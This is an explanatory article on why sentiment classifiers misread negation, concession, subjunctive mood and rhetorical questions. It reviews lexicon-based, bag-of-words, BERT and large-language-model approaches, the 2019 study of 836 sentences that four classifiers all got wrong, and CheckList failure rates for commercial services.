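# How sentiment classifiers misread negation, concession, subjunctive mood and rhetorical questions

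## How a sentiment classifier works and how sentence structure changes polarity

Sentiment analysis is the branch of language technology that aims to determine automatically whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. A sentiment classifier is a program that does this by labelling the text's polarity as positive, negative or neutral.

A sentiment classifier takes a text, such as a film review, a tweet or a single sentence, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. The shortest list has two labels, positive and negative, and a three-label list adds neutral. Five-label lists usually copy star ratings and run from very negative to very positive. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) used Amazon reviews labelled this way, alongside several three-label collections, in *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*. Neutral can mean that a text expresses no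 opinion or that its good and bad opinions balance. In their three-label data, Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez discarded the reviews with no opinion and labelled as neutral those whose positive and negative opinions balanced.

Sentiment classifiers are used mostly in business and politics. Taboada's linguistic survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2016) mentions search engines that sort reviews, companies that monitor their reputation online, pollsters who follow political discussion instead of asking questions, and investors who follow message boards. A classifier can label a whole document, one sentence, or one aspect of a product, such as its battery. Grammar can reverse a word's polarity at the sentence level.

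### Four kinds of classifier

A lexicon-based method starts from a dictionary of sentiment words, which are positive or negative by themselves. The program looks up each word of the text and adds or averages the scores it finds. *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes one such system, SO-CAL, which scores words from -5 to +5: "good" has +3, "excellent" +5 and "terrible" -5. The method's main attraction is that anyone can trace the final label back to particular words. A plain sum ignores word order, but SO-CAL adds hand-written rules that take into account which words a negating word or an intensifier such as "very" applies to.

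A bag-of-words model learns its word weights from labelled examples. In 2002 Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?*, trained three such models on 700 positive and 700 negative film reviews, reducing each review to a record of which of 16,165 words it contained. One of the models, Naive Bayes, estimates how probable each word is in positive and in negative reviews and picks the label c for which this product is larger:

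P(c) × P(word 1 | c) × P(word 2 | c) × …

A model that multiplies together one score for each word ignores word order, because a product is the same in any order. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" contain the same words, so the model must give them the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

Even so, the best of these models reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 58% and 64% for word lists that two graduate students drew up from intuition. Pang and colleagues also tried to restore some information about word order by marking every word between a negating word and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" after "not" counted as a different word from plain "good". Leaving the marks out made the results only negligibly worse. Either the method was too crude or average accuracy barely reflects how well a model handles negation, and later evidence supports at least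 the second explanation.

The third kind is a fine-tuned neural model. The best-known starting point is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). They hid 15% of the word pieces in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and trained a network to predict the hidden pieces from the words on both sides. To make a sentiment classifier, a developer adds one output layer and continues training on labelled texts. The model then gives a probability for each label. The network receives each word with a numerical code for its position, so it can use word order.

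A sentiment classifier may not make use of word order. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took sentences that BERT-type models had classified correctly and shuffled the words at random. The sentences came from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review sentences. About 84% of the predictions stayed the same. This is limited evidence against the models, since a person shown "film thrilling the performances are" would also answer "positive". But it does show that SST-2 seldom requires word order, so a model can do well there without learning much about it.

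A large language model can classify sentiment from an instruction alone, without labelled training texts from its user. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, wrote "Classify the sentiment of the following review as either 'positive' or 'negative'" and asked for a one-word reply. A longer prompt in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) assigns the model the role of an expert on film reviews and lists five labels. On average, prompting roughly matches fine-tuning, at least on the related task of sorting texts into four emotions. There, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, found the best prompted systems about one point (on a scale of 100) behind fine-tuned models, though on individual datasets either approach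 won by as much as 22 points.

Large language models of the GPT type process words in order, and each word can draw only on those to its left. The label comes after the whole text, so it can draw on every word. But these models, too, can fail to use the words available to them. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeat their original answer in 37–71% of cases when "not" is added to the question, replying "Madrid", for example, when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. They tested factual questions, and the rate for sentiment may be quite different.

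### One sum, two polarities

The table gives two scores for each of four remarks about a meal, using an invented word list in which "good" scores +3 and every other word, including "not" and "hot", scores 0. The first score is the plain sum, and the second is the sum under a rule that moves a negated word four points towards the opposite pole.

| Sentence | Plain sum | Sum with negation rule | Actual polarity |
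|---|---|---|---|
| The food was good. | +3 | +3 | positive |
| The food was not good. | +3 | -1 | negative |
| The food would have been good if it had been hot. | +3 | +3 | negative |
| Who would call this food good? | +3 | +3 | negative |

The plain sum never moves, because "good" is the only word that scores. A listener hears praise once and a complaint three times.

Taboada describes the four-point rule for SO-CAL. A simpler rule reverses the sign, which turns "not good" into -3 and "not excellent" into -5, making "not excellent" the more negative phrase. Moving the score by four points gives "not excellent" +1, which is closer to how people use the phrase.

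Neither rule helps with the conditional or the question, because those sentences contain no negating word. If the program ignores sentiment words near "would", the sums fall to 0 and it labels both sentences neutral, which still misses the complaint. It also misses the praise in "I would call this food good".

A bag-of-words model has slightly more information, because it can learn weights for "not", "would" and the question mark. Pang and colleagues put "?" on a list of signs of negative sentiment after looking at their data. A negative weight on "?" could lead the model to label "Who would call this food good?" correctly as negative, but it would also push "Who could ask for a better meal?" toward negative, which is wrong.

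### The constructions

Negation denies part of a sentence, through a word such as "not", "never" or "nobody" or through a prefix, as in "unworthy". The part it applies to is the negation scope, which can be hard to find even though the negating word is easy to find. Taboada's example is "John is not the best candidate because he happens to have a Ph.D." On one reading, John is still the best candidate, and the speaker denies only that the degree is the reason. A negation whose scope leaves out the sentiment word, as on this reading, is called an irrelevant negation. "Not only" is a common source of irrelevant negations. *A Perspective on Sentiment Analysis* (Paramesha and Ravishankar, 2014) gives the example of a review that begins "Not only is this phone expensive", which does not deny that the phone is expensive.

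Concession grants one point and asserts a contrasting one, in forms such as "A but B" or "although A, B". The asserted point usually carries more weight. "The food was good, but the service was terrible" reads as a complaint, while "The service was terrible, but the food was good" reads almost as a recommendation. If "good" scores +3 and "terrible" scores -5, the word scores in both sentences add up to -2. The pattern can also span a whole review. Pang and colleagues quote a reviewer who says a film "should be brilliant", praises the plot and the cast, and concludes that it can't hold up.

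Irrealis covers the conditional, subjunctive and imperative forms, which speakers use for what they do not assert as fact. Benamara, Taboada and Mathieu (2017), in *Evaluative Language Beyond Bags of Words*, place it in a wider class that also includes negation, questions, modal verbs such as "might", and verbs such as "think" and "want". Sentiment words in these settings are unreliable in different ways, which makes it hard to write rules for them. For example, "I thought this movie would be as good as the Grinch", from Taboada's survey, implies disappointment, while "I want to buy a good cell phone", from Paramesha and Ravishankar, expresses no opinion of any phone.

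A speaker asks a rhetorical question to make a point, without wanting an answer. It may contain no sentiment word, as in "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which Pang and colleagues used to show why sentiment is harder to detect than topic. The question form alone does not determine polarity. Paramesha and Ravishankar give "What's wrong with the pilot?" as a neutral question despite the word "wrong", though it might not be neutral if a passenger asked it.

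A single sentence can combine these constructions. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" contains an irrealis "would", a concession and a negation, and its only sentiment word, "awful", is negative. A rule that reverses the polarity of words after "not" has no effect here, because "awful" comes before the negation and is not repeated after it.

### Errors with other causes

Sarcasm can mislead a classifier even when a sentence's grammar is simple. Taboada cites the book review title "Great for insomniacs", which is an insult despite its ordinary structure and positive word. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, roughly matched people at judging sentiment but struggled with sarcasm.

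A lack of world knowledge is a related problem. "Love the cover" is damning only to a reader who knows that the cover is the least important part of a book.

Unknown words are mainly a problem for lexicon-based methods. English sentiment dictionaries range from about 5,000 entries to almost 76,000, according to Taboada, whose group found that larger dictionaries tend to add noise. A dictionary can also give a word the wrong value for the subject. For example, "rises" is positive when it describes a share price but may be negative when it describes a pulse.

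Sometimes the label is at fault. Mohammad (2017), in *Challenges in Sentiment Analysis*, considers the remark that a pop star has suffered a fatal overdose. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader with no feelings about it, so annotators have to decide in advance whose sentiment they are labelling. Some datasets take their labels from a program. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, a 2026 study of policy sentiment, notes that its early scores measure agreement with the word list that seeded its labels, not accuracy against human judgement. A classifier that handled negation better than the list would score lower on such labels.

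An error is structural if it disappears when someone rewords the sentence as a direct statement with the same meaning. If a classifier fails on "Who would call this food good?" but succeeds on "This food is not good", the question form probably caused the error. Structural errors are not always easy to separate from other kinds. "Trees died for this book?", another of Taboada's review titles, is a rhetorical question, but it is also sarcastic and relies on the reader knowing that paper is made from trees.

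### Accuracy and what an average can hide

Accuracy is the percentage of texts that a classifier labels correctly. Researchers measure it on a test set, which consists of labelled texts kept out of training. Pang and colleagues split their reviews into three parts, tested on each part after training on the other two, and averaged the results. Half of their reviews were positive and half were negative, so guessing would have scored 50%.

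Accuracy can mislead badly when a collection's texts are not evenly balanced across sentiment levels, and few collections are. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) compares several trained models with a rule that always answers "neutral". When answers within one sentiment level counted as correct, the rule scored 84.1%, and no model beat it. The rule scored zero on texts that were not close to neutral.

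Rare sentence types cause the same problem, but it is harder to see. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SST-2. Its macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the positive and negative labels equal weight, was 0.94 on sentences without negation and 0.93 on sentences with it. They then checked by hand whether removing the negation from each of 263 sentences would change the correct label. The model scored 0.95 on the sentences where it would not and 0.86 on those where it would.

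The overall score hardly moved because few sentences depend on negation for their label. Negation appears in 16% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 22.6–29.9% in general English, and it made no difference to the label in 63% of the cases that Hossain and colleagues checked. That leaves roughly 6% of sentences in which negation affects the label. A classifier that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still be about 94% accurate.

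Nobody appears to have repeated this test with a model from 2025 or 2026, but newer models show a similar gap on other tests. In February 2026, Rajiv and colleagues gave 500 French product reviews, half of them positive, to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models classified between 95.4% and 96.8% of the reviews correctly. Each got 99.2% of the negative reviews right, but only between 91.6% and 94.4% of the positive ones. Of the 14 to 21 positive reviews that each model labelled negative, 67–79% contained words such as "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately), typically because a satisfied customer had mentioned a flaw. This is consistent with the models misreading concession, but the evidence would be stronger if the study had also counted those words in the positive reviews that the models got right.

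## The 836 sentences that four classifiers all misread

An average can hide rare sentence types, so some researchers start with the mistakes and look for what they have in common. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, ran four classifiers on the same sentences, kept those that all four got wrong, and labelled them by hand for features such as negation, idiom and sarcasm. The classifiers are old now, BERT being the most advanced, but the study still matters because later work reuses its categories and because it narrows down which negations cause trouble.

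### Six collections and four classifiers

The sentences came from six English collections that other researchers had labelled: MPQA (news reports), OpeNER (hotel reviews), SemEval 2013 (tweets), the Täckström collection (product reviews), the Thelwall collection (short social-media posts) and SST (film reviews).

The four classifiers were a bag-of-words model, a BiLSTM, a model built on ELMo, and BERT. A BiLSTM is a neural network that reads a sentence word by word from both ends, keeping a memory of what it has read. ELMo gives each word a numerical representation that depends on the words around it, and a second network turns these representations into a label. Barnes and colleagues trained each model separately on each collection and tested it on held-out sentences from the same collection, 7,162 in all.

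| Collection | Possible labels | BERT's accuracy | Missed by all four | Left after removing wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | 3 | 62.3% | 39 | 33 |
| OpeNER | 4 | 84.2% | 29 | 23 |
| SemEval 2013 | 3 | 75.1% | 249 | 151 |
| SST | 5 | 53.0% | 452 | 361 |
| Täckström | 3 | 60.2% | 129 | 95 |
| Thelwall | 3 | 63.9% | 215 | 173 |
| Total | | | 1,113 | 836 |

BERT came first on all six datasets. The BiLSTM, which can use word order, did worse than the bag-of-words model on four of them, so being able to use word order did not help much by itself.

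BERT scored 53.0% on SST, where it had to choose among five labels, while such models score above 90% on SST-2, which has only two. Answering "positive" when the label was "strongly positive" counted as an error. Of the 836 sentences, 198 have one of the two strong labels, and in some of those the classifiers may have got the direction right and only the strength wrong.

BERT made roughly 2,500 errors, so the 1,113 shared ones are less than half. Requiring the bag-of-words model to fail as well removes every sentence whose individual words were enough to give the right answer. The words in the remaining sentences mislead or give little help. The collection is therefore useful for finding structural errors, but it is a poor sample of BERT's errors in general.

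### The 277 wrong labels

Barnes and colleagues removed 277 of the 1,113 sentences, about a quarter, because they judged that the original labels were wrong. Wrong labels account for more of the sentences than any linguistic feature does. Tweets were the worst affected, with 98 of the 249 SemEval sentences removed, compared with 91 of the 452 from SST.

Removing the mislabelled sentences makes sense, since a classifier that disagrees with a mistaken label may well be right. But the annotator had to judge which labels were mistaken, and Barnes and colleagues published no figure for agreement between annotators. De Andrade, Cunha and colleagues raise this objection in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (2024). If the annotator blamed the label too readily, some truly hard sentences are missing from the 836, most likely those whose polarity is debatable.

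De Andrade and colleagues repeated the exercise with more annotators. They gathered the reviews that five BERT-based classifiers got wrong in three collections labelled only positive or negative. Four people then examined each of 60 such reviews per collection. They blamed the original label in 33% of the Amazon product reviews, and in 16.7% and 6.7% of the reviews in two film collections. One Amazon review labelled as positive reads "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months". The 2019 share of a quarter falls inside this range, though the 20% for SST is higher than either figure for films. The later study's agreement rates, between 81% and 87%, overstate how much the annotators agreed, because two votes out of four counted as a consensus if the other two were split.

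Nobody checked the sentences that at least one classifier got "right", so the 277 are a minimum. Some of the other 6,000 or so test sentences probably have wrong labels that a classifier happened to match.

### The error categories

The annotation scheme had 19 labels, one of which marked a wrong original label. The other 18 covered linguistic features and related matters such as emoji, and a sentence could have several of them. In the notes released with the data, Barnes (2019) gives the example of a review that calls its film "a blandly cinematic surgical examination of what makes a joke a joke", which is labelled for positive sentiment, idiom, negation and sarcasm. The labels on such a sentence don't show which feature misled the classifiers.

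The table lists the categories that concern sentence structure, with idiom and sarcasm for comparison. Barnes and colleagues wrote the examples themselves to guide annotation.

| Category | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed polarity | 185 | The plot was nice, but a little slow. |
| Idiom | 132 | It's not my cup of tea. |
| Negation | 97 | It was not good. |
| Amplifier | 79 | It was really good. |
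| Comparative | 68 | It was better than the first hotel. |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 | I love it when people yell at me first thing in the morning. |
| Shifter | 50 | They denied him the scholarship. |
| Modality | 38 | I would have loved the room if it had been bigger. |
| Reducer | 13 | It was kind of bad. |

These counts cover all 1,113 sentences, including the wrongly labelled ones. Negation therefore appears in about 9% of the shared errors. Whether that is a lot depends on how common negation is in the sentences the classifiers got right, which Barnes and colleagues don't report.

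Several large categories have little to do with structure. The annotator found no sentiment in 214 sentences, non-standard spelling or hashtags in 180, and a "desirable element" in 144, as in "It had a pool", where a reader has to know that guests like pools. The seven structural categories in the table account for about a third of the feature labels. The scheme has no category for rhetorical questions, so any that the classifiers misread are spread among the other categories.

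A shifter is a verb that changes the polarity of what follows without being a negating word. The most common one in the data was "miss", as in "We miss the quirky amazement that used to come along". "Amazement" is a positive word, but the reviewer is saying that the film lacks it. Modality covers "would", "could" and similar verbs, so it overlaps with irrealis. The modal verb often didn't change the sentiment, but it did in "Still, I thought it could have been more." That sentence contains no clearly negative word, so a classifier has to infer from "could have been" that it wasn't.

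In a comparative sentence, a classifier has to work out which side the writer is judging. One reviewer writes that a film will "stay in the shadow of its two older, more accessible Qatsi siblings", where "more accessible" praises the other two films.

Mixed polarity is the biggest structural category, with 185 sentences. Some praise one thing and criticise another, while others do both to the same thing. Nearly a third contain a "but" clause, and Barnes and colleagues suggest that a classifier could get these right by splitting them at "but". Splitting helps if the user wants separate opinions on the plot and the pace, but it does not determine which single label the whole sentence should get. The original annotators were inconsistent about this too, labelling 45% of the mixed sentences neutral and the rest positive or negative. Always trusting the half after "but" would fail on the neutral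 ones. A later annotator thought the original label was completely wrong for 34 of the 185, not counting cases where only the strength was in doubt.

### Which negations misled the classifiers

To find out why classifiers misread some negated sentences, Barnes and colleagues compared them with negated sentences the classifiers got right. They describe a sample of 100 but don't make clear whether this means 100 of each kind. No negating word was harder for the classifiers than the others.

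They then measured distance. If the negating word n is at position ind(n) in the sentence and the sentiment word se at position ind(se), the distance is

d = |ind(se) − ind(n)|

The distance d between a negation and the sentiment word is 1 in "not good" and 3 in "not a very good". If distance made negation harder to classify, errors would increase as d grows. The average d was 2.7 for the misclassified sentences and 2.5 for the correct ones, which is practically the same. Barnes and colleagues conclude that negation scope does not explain the errors. But the figures only rule out distance, because a sentiment word can be right next to "not" and outside its scope, or several words away and inside it.

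Negation of a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", appeared in 8% of the errors and 3% of the comparison sentences. If the sample had 100 of each, those are only eight and three sentences, too few to support a conclusion.

The large difference was in irrelevant negation, which appeared in 80% of the sentences the classifiers got right and in 25% of those they got wrong. The finding is easy to read backwards, since one might expect irrelevant negations to be the confusing ones. Consider two invented reviews:

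- "The staff were lovely and we did not have to queue."
- "The staff were not lovely and we had to queue."

A classifier that ignores "not" labels both sentences positive because both contain "lovely". It is right about the first, where the negation does not apply to "lovely", and wrong about the second, where it does. Irrelevant negations will therefore be common among its correct answers, and relevant ones among its errors. A classifier that reversed the polarity of every sentence containing "not" would show the opposite pattern. The figures match the classifier that ignores "not", and Barnes and colleagues infer that sentiment classifiers learn to ignore most negations.

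That seems right in direction but too strong. The 80% and the 25% describe the makeup of the two groups, not how often the classifiers failed. If negated sentences ended up among the 836 as often as sentences in general (11.7% of the time), and the comparison group was everything else, all four classifiers would have failed on about 33% of the relevant negations and about 4% of the irrelevant ones. They would be about eight times as likely to all fail when the negation was relevant, but in about two cases out of three at least one classifier would still have got the sentence right. It may have done so without interpreting the negation, for instance by treating "not" as a mildly negative word.

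A classifier also loses little accuracy by learning to ignore negation. The same assumption implies that only about a quarter of the negations in the test sentences affect the sentiment expression. In the SST-2 sample that Hossain and colleagues checked, negation mattered in 37% of cases. At either rate, a model that ignores every "not" is right more often than one that always reverses the polarity.

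Barnes and colleagues followed this up a year later in *Improving sentiment analysis with multi-task learning of negation* (2020), where they trained a BiLSTM-type network to recognise negation as well as sentiment. It classified sentiment better than a network trained on sentiment labels alone. That fits the diagnosis, since teaching negation separately would help little if the network had already handled it well.

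### Training on phrases

The 2019 study also tested training on phrase labels as a remedy. SST labels the polarity of every phrase as well as every sentence, with 155,019 labelled phrases and 8,544 labelled sentences. A model can learn the effect of "not" directly from phrase labels, because "good" and "not good" each have their own label. With sentence labels only, it has to infer that effect from one label for about twenty words.

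Barnes and colleagues trained one BERT model on the sentences and another on the phrases. Training on phrases raised accuracy only slightly on the ordinary SST test set, from 53.0% to 55.1%. The gain on the 836 sentences was larger but varied widely between categories. The table includes the number of correctly labelled sentences in each category, calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Sentences | Trained on sentences | Trained on phrases |
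|---|---|---|---|
| All | 836 | 23.0% | 31.1% |
| Negation | 88 | 23.9% | 38.6% |
| Amplifier | 72 | 13.9% | 31.9% |
| Reducer | 13 | 7.7% | 23.1% |
| Mixed polarity | 151 | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| Comparative | 60 | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Modality | 35 | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Sarcasm or irony | 48 | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| Shifter | 45 | 33.3% | 24.4% |

The phrase-trained model got 34 sentences with negation right, and the other model got 21. Barnes and colleagues conclude that phrase labels mainly help with sentiment that builds up from parts, as in negated and intensified phrases. They also count world knowledge among the big gains, but accuracy on those sentences rose from 14.9% to 21.6%, a smaller rise than for the whole collection. The phrase-trained model got only one more modality sentence right than the other model.

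According to a footnote in the study, the sentence-trained BERT scores zero on the 361 sentences from SST, which complicates the comparison. It could not have scored higher, because it is one of the four classifiers whose failures defined the collection, and every SST sentence it classified correctly had already been excluded. All of its correct answers, about 192, come from the 475 sentences from the other five datasets.

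The phrase-trained model had no part in the selection, so it could get any of the 836 right. Almost any other model would get some of the 361 right, including the same BERT retrained on the same sentences from a different random start, because classifiers that are uncertain about a sentence do not always make the same mistake. *DynaSent* (2020), a later collection of difficult sentences gathered with a model's help, has the same feature, and reports that performance on its first round is at chance "by construction".

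The phrase-trained model leads by 68 sentences. If it did no better than its rival on the other five collections, a net lead on only 19% of the SST sentences would account for all 68. Barnes and colleagues did not report scores by collection, so the study doesn't show how much of the lead comes from better training and how much from the selection. Scoring both models on the 475 sentences alone would have given a fairer comparison.

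The differences between categories are better evidence than the overall gain. The way the sentences were selected can only lower the sentence-trained model's score, so it cannot explain why the phrase-trained model did worse on shifters and sarcasm. It could still have inflated the gain on negation if many of the negated sentences came from SST. Phrase training probably helps with negation, but likely by less than 14.7 points.

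### Later work with the sentences and the categories

Dankers and Titov (2022), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, used the annotated SST sentences to check their method of ranking sentences by how far their polarity follows from the polarity of their parts. They trained a network that builds up a sentence phrase by phrase, and a second version that could pass only limited information from each phrase to the next level. They took a larger difference between the two networks' representations of a sentence to mean that less of its meaning came from simple combination. Sentences in the 2019 categories differed more than the average SST sentence did. This mildly supports the idea that the categories mark sentences where adding up the parts fails. But four classifiers had missed all of these sentences, so they might have stood out whatever their category.

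Dankers and Lucas (2023), in *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, studied the same question by asking people to rate 259 SST phrases. They then swapped one half of each phrase for another of the same polarity and had people rate the result. In 67 phrases the polarity was clearly different from what the swapped versions predicted, as in "all the excitement of eating oatmeal". RoBERTa-large scored an F1 of 0.47 on all 259 phrases and 0.37 on those 67. Figures of speech were over-represented among the 67. Phrases that combined a positive half with a negative half departed most from the prediction, and the mixed sentences of 2019 also combine positive and negative parts.

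De Andrade and colleagues based their list of error types partly on the 2019 list. Their collections have only two labels, so none of the errors is merely a difference in strength. The classifiers misread product reviews most often because the reviews were ambivalent, while sarcasm was prominent among the errors in film reviews. The evaluators chose a linguistic cause for 52 reviews whose wording should have been enough to give the right answer. Only 14 of these were product reviews. In those, comparisons and contrasts with words such as "but" made up more than half of the causes, and negation was another major cause.

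Evidence on large language models is indirect. *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT handled negated and speculative sentences, some of them from SST-2, better than a fine-tuned BERT. The SST-2 sentences were found by searching for words such as "never", which also finds negations irrelevant to the sentiment, so the result doesn't establish how well ChatGPT handles negation that affects the sentiment.

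Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to label about 150,000 sentences and phrases from SST. With three labels available, the model's choice matched the human annotators' in about 71% of cases. Most disagreements involved the neutral label. In 2,735 cases, or 1.8%, one label was positive and the other negative, and in 2,505 of those the model's label was the negative one. The researchers studied 457 of these opposite judgements closely and found that the causes included sarcasm, double negation and reviews that depend on outside knowledge.

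The examples show that either the model or the human score can be wrong. One reviewer wrote that "the only possible complaint" about the film *Spirited Away* is that it allows the viewer no rest. The human score was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-4o classified the sentence as negative, apparently misreading praise as a complaint. Another reviewer warned that a film would disappoint action fans, then added that "it still comes off as a touching, transcendent love story". GPT-4o classified this as positive, which is the natural reading of a concession that ends in praise, but the human score was 0.27. Both count as disagreements between model and human, although only the first looks like a model error.

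Most of the 361 SST sentences should be among those GPT-4o classified, but Messerschmidt and colleagues do not report results for them separately. Nobody appears to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 model on the 836 sentences. Such a test would be easy to run, because Barnes released the sentences with a script that computes a model's accuracy for each category from its answers. But the sentences and their labels have been public since 2019, so a recent model may have been trained on them.

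## Negation: tests of commercial services and of later models

Barnes and colleagues concluded in 2019 that sentiment classifiers learn to ignore most negations, but they had to infer this from sentences that were complicated in other ways too. A more direct method is to write sentences whose polarity depends on a negation and count how many a classifier gets wrong. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues did this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) with three commercial services and two research models. One service failed on more than half of a set of sentences like "The food is not poor."

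### Early remedies

By then developers had been trying to handle negation for almost twenty years. *A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis* (Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues, 2010) reviewed their methods. Most of these mark words, change scores or look for the scope of the negation, and all of them fail on simple sentences.

Pang and colleagues tagged every word between "not" and the next punctuation mark, but this hardly affected accuracy. Wiegand and colleagues explain why. The model treats "good" and the tagged "good" as unrelated words, so nothing it learns about one carries over to the other. Most tagged words are also rare, so the model has few examples to learn from. Finally, long reviews repeat themselves, so if only one or two of a review's twenty opinions include a negation, a classifier can misread those and still label the review correctly.

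Marking fails on the sentence "I do not like the design but it contains some intriguing functions" (shortened from one in the survey). No punctuation mark separates "not" from "intriguing", so the program tags "intriguing" as negated too.

In 2004 Polanyi and Zaenen proposed reversing the score of a negated word. SentiStrength, a lexicon-based program, uses a milder version, multiplying the score by -0.5. *Exploiting the Unique Expression for Improved Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering Text* (2021) quotes a programmer's message on which this rule fails: "not to worry, it was a permissions issue with the file". "Worry" has a negative score, so SentiStrength labels the message positive, though it is neutral. SO-CAL's rule of moving the score by four points would also make the message positive unless "worry" scored -4 or lower. The 2021 study's method treats the negated word as neutral,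 which gives the right label here but would also make "not good" neutral.

All of these rules depend on knowing which words the negation applies to, known as its scope. The crudest method, a fixed window, counts a sentiment word as negated if a negating word is among the four words before it. This misses the negation in "No politically prudent Israeli could support either of them", where "no" comes five words before "support". Later programs used a parser, which works out the grammatical links between words. Councill, McDonald and Velikovich (2010), in *What's Great and What's Not*, trained a program on a parser's output to recognise the scope of a negation.

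Even a perfect scope detector fails on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", because "wasn't" negates "awful", which appears only in the first clause.

### How CheckList generates sentences

The sentence about the plane comes from CheckList, a testing method from Ribeiro and colleagues. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers often give a program inputs and check the outputs without looking at the code. A CheckList user chooses an ability, such as handling negation, and writes simple sentences that any competent classifier should get right. The percentage of these sentences that a classifier gets wrong is its failure rate.

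To produce sentences in bulk, the user writes a template with slots:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Each slot has a list of words or phrases. The negations might be "didn't" and "can't say I", the verbs "love" and "like", and the things "food", "flight" and "service". The software generates every combination, so these lists give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and three lists of twenty entries would give 8,000. Every sentence should be classified as negative, so nobody has to label them one by one. Google's service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

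The software also helps to fill the lists. The user leaves a gap, as in "I really ___ the flight", and RoBERTa suggests words that fit. Its suggestions here included "enjoyed" and "loved" but also "regret", so someone still has to sort the words by polarity.

Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. The six who worked without CheckList wrote about six tests each, with about seven sentences per test, and none of them tested negation. The six who had both CheckList's list of abilities and its templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests each, with 198 sentences per test.

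In *Multilingual CheckList*, K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) adapted the sentiment templates, including those for negation, to Hindi and nine other languages. Word order differs too much between languages to translate the templates directly, so they translated complete sentences and used a program to extract templates from the translations.

### Failure rates of the five systems

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend in November 2019, and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had been fine-tuned on the film reviews of SST-2 and reached 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy on that dataset. The test sentences were about airlines.

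The table gives failure rates in per cent. Three of the rows contain no negation and are there for comparison.

| Test | Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment word | That cabin crew is extraordinary. | positive | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated negative | The food is not poor. | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
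| Negation at the end | I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated positive, neutral words between | I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Question answered "Yes" | Do I think that is an awkward customer service? Yes. | negative | 9.0 | 57.6 | 20.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
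| Question answered "No" | Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Plain neutral | That is a private aircraft. | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral | This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

Ribeiro and colleagues accepted two of the three labels for a negated negative, which is reasonable, since "Not bad!", an example in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), is an understatement that can mean anything from "acceptable" to "very good". But accepting two labels also makes the test easy. A program that guessed at random would fail only a third of the time, while Google's service failed on 54.2% of the "not poor" sentences.

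The results for negation at the end are the easiest to interpret, because only a negative label counts as wrong. Microsoft's and Amazon's services must therefore have labelled every sentence negative, which is the polarity of "awful". Labelling at random would have produced some correct answers.

The sentences with neutral words in the middle are harder to interpret, because both "positive" and "neutral" count as errors and Ribeiro and colleagues do not say which label the systems gave. The results still suggest that distance can matter. Barnes and colleagues found almost no difference in distance between the negated sentences that classifiers got right and those they got wrong, but the average distance was under three words. In the Tuesday sentence, "great" comes ten words after "wouldn't". A classifier may handle the usual distances but fail at longer ones that are rare in reviews.

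The sentences with "Yes" and "No" differ only in the last word, so they show the effect of negation most clearly. Microsoft's failure rate rises from 9.0% with "Yes" to 96.8% with "No". BERT and RoBERTa fail on about 55% of the "No" sentences, which may be an average of two opposite results. The set contains both "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." and "Do I think this company is bad? No." A model that simply treated "No" as negative would get the first right and the second wrong.

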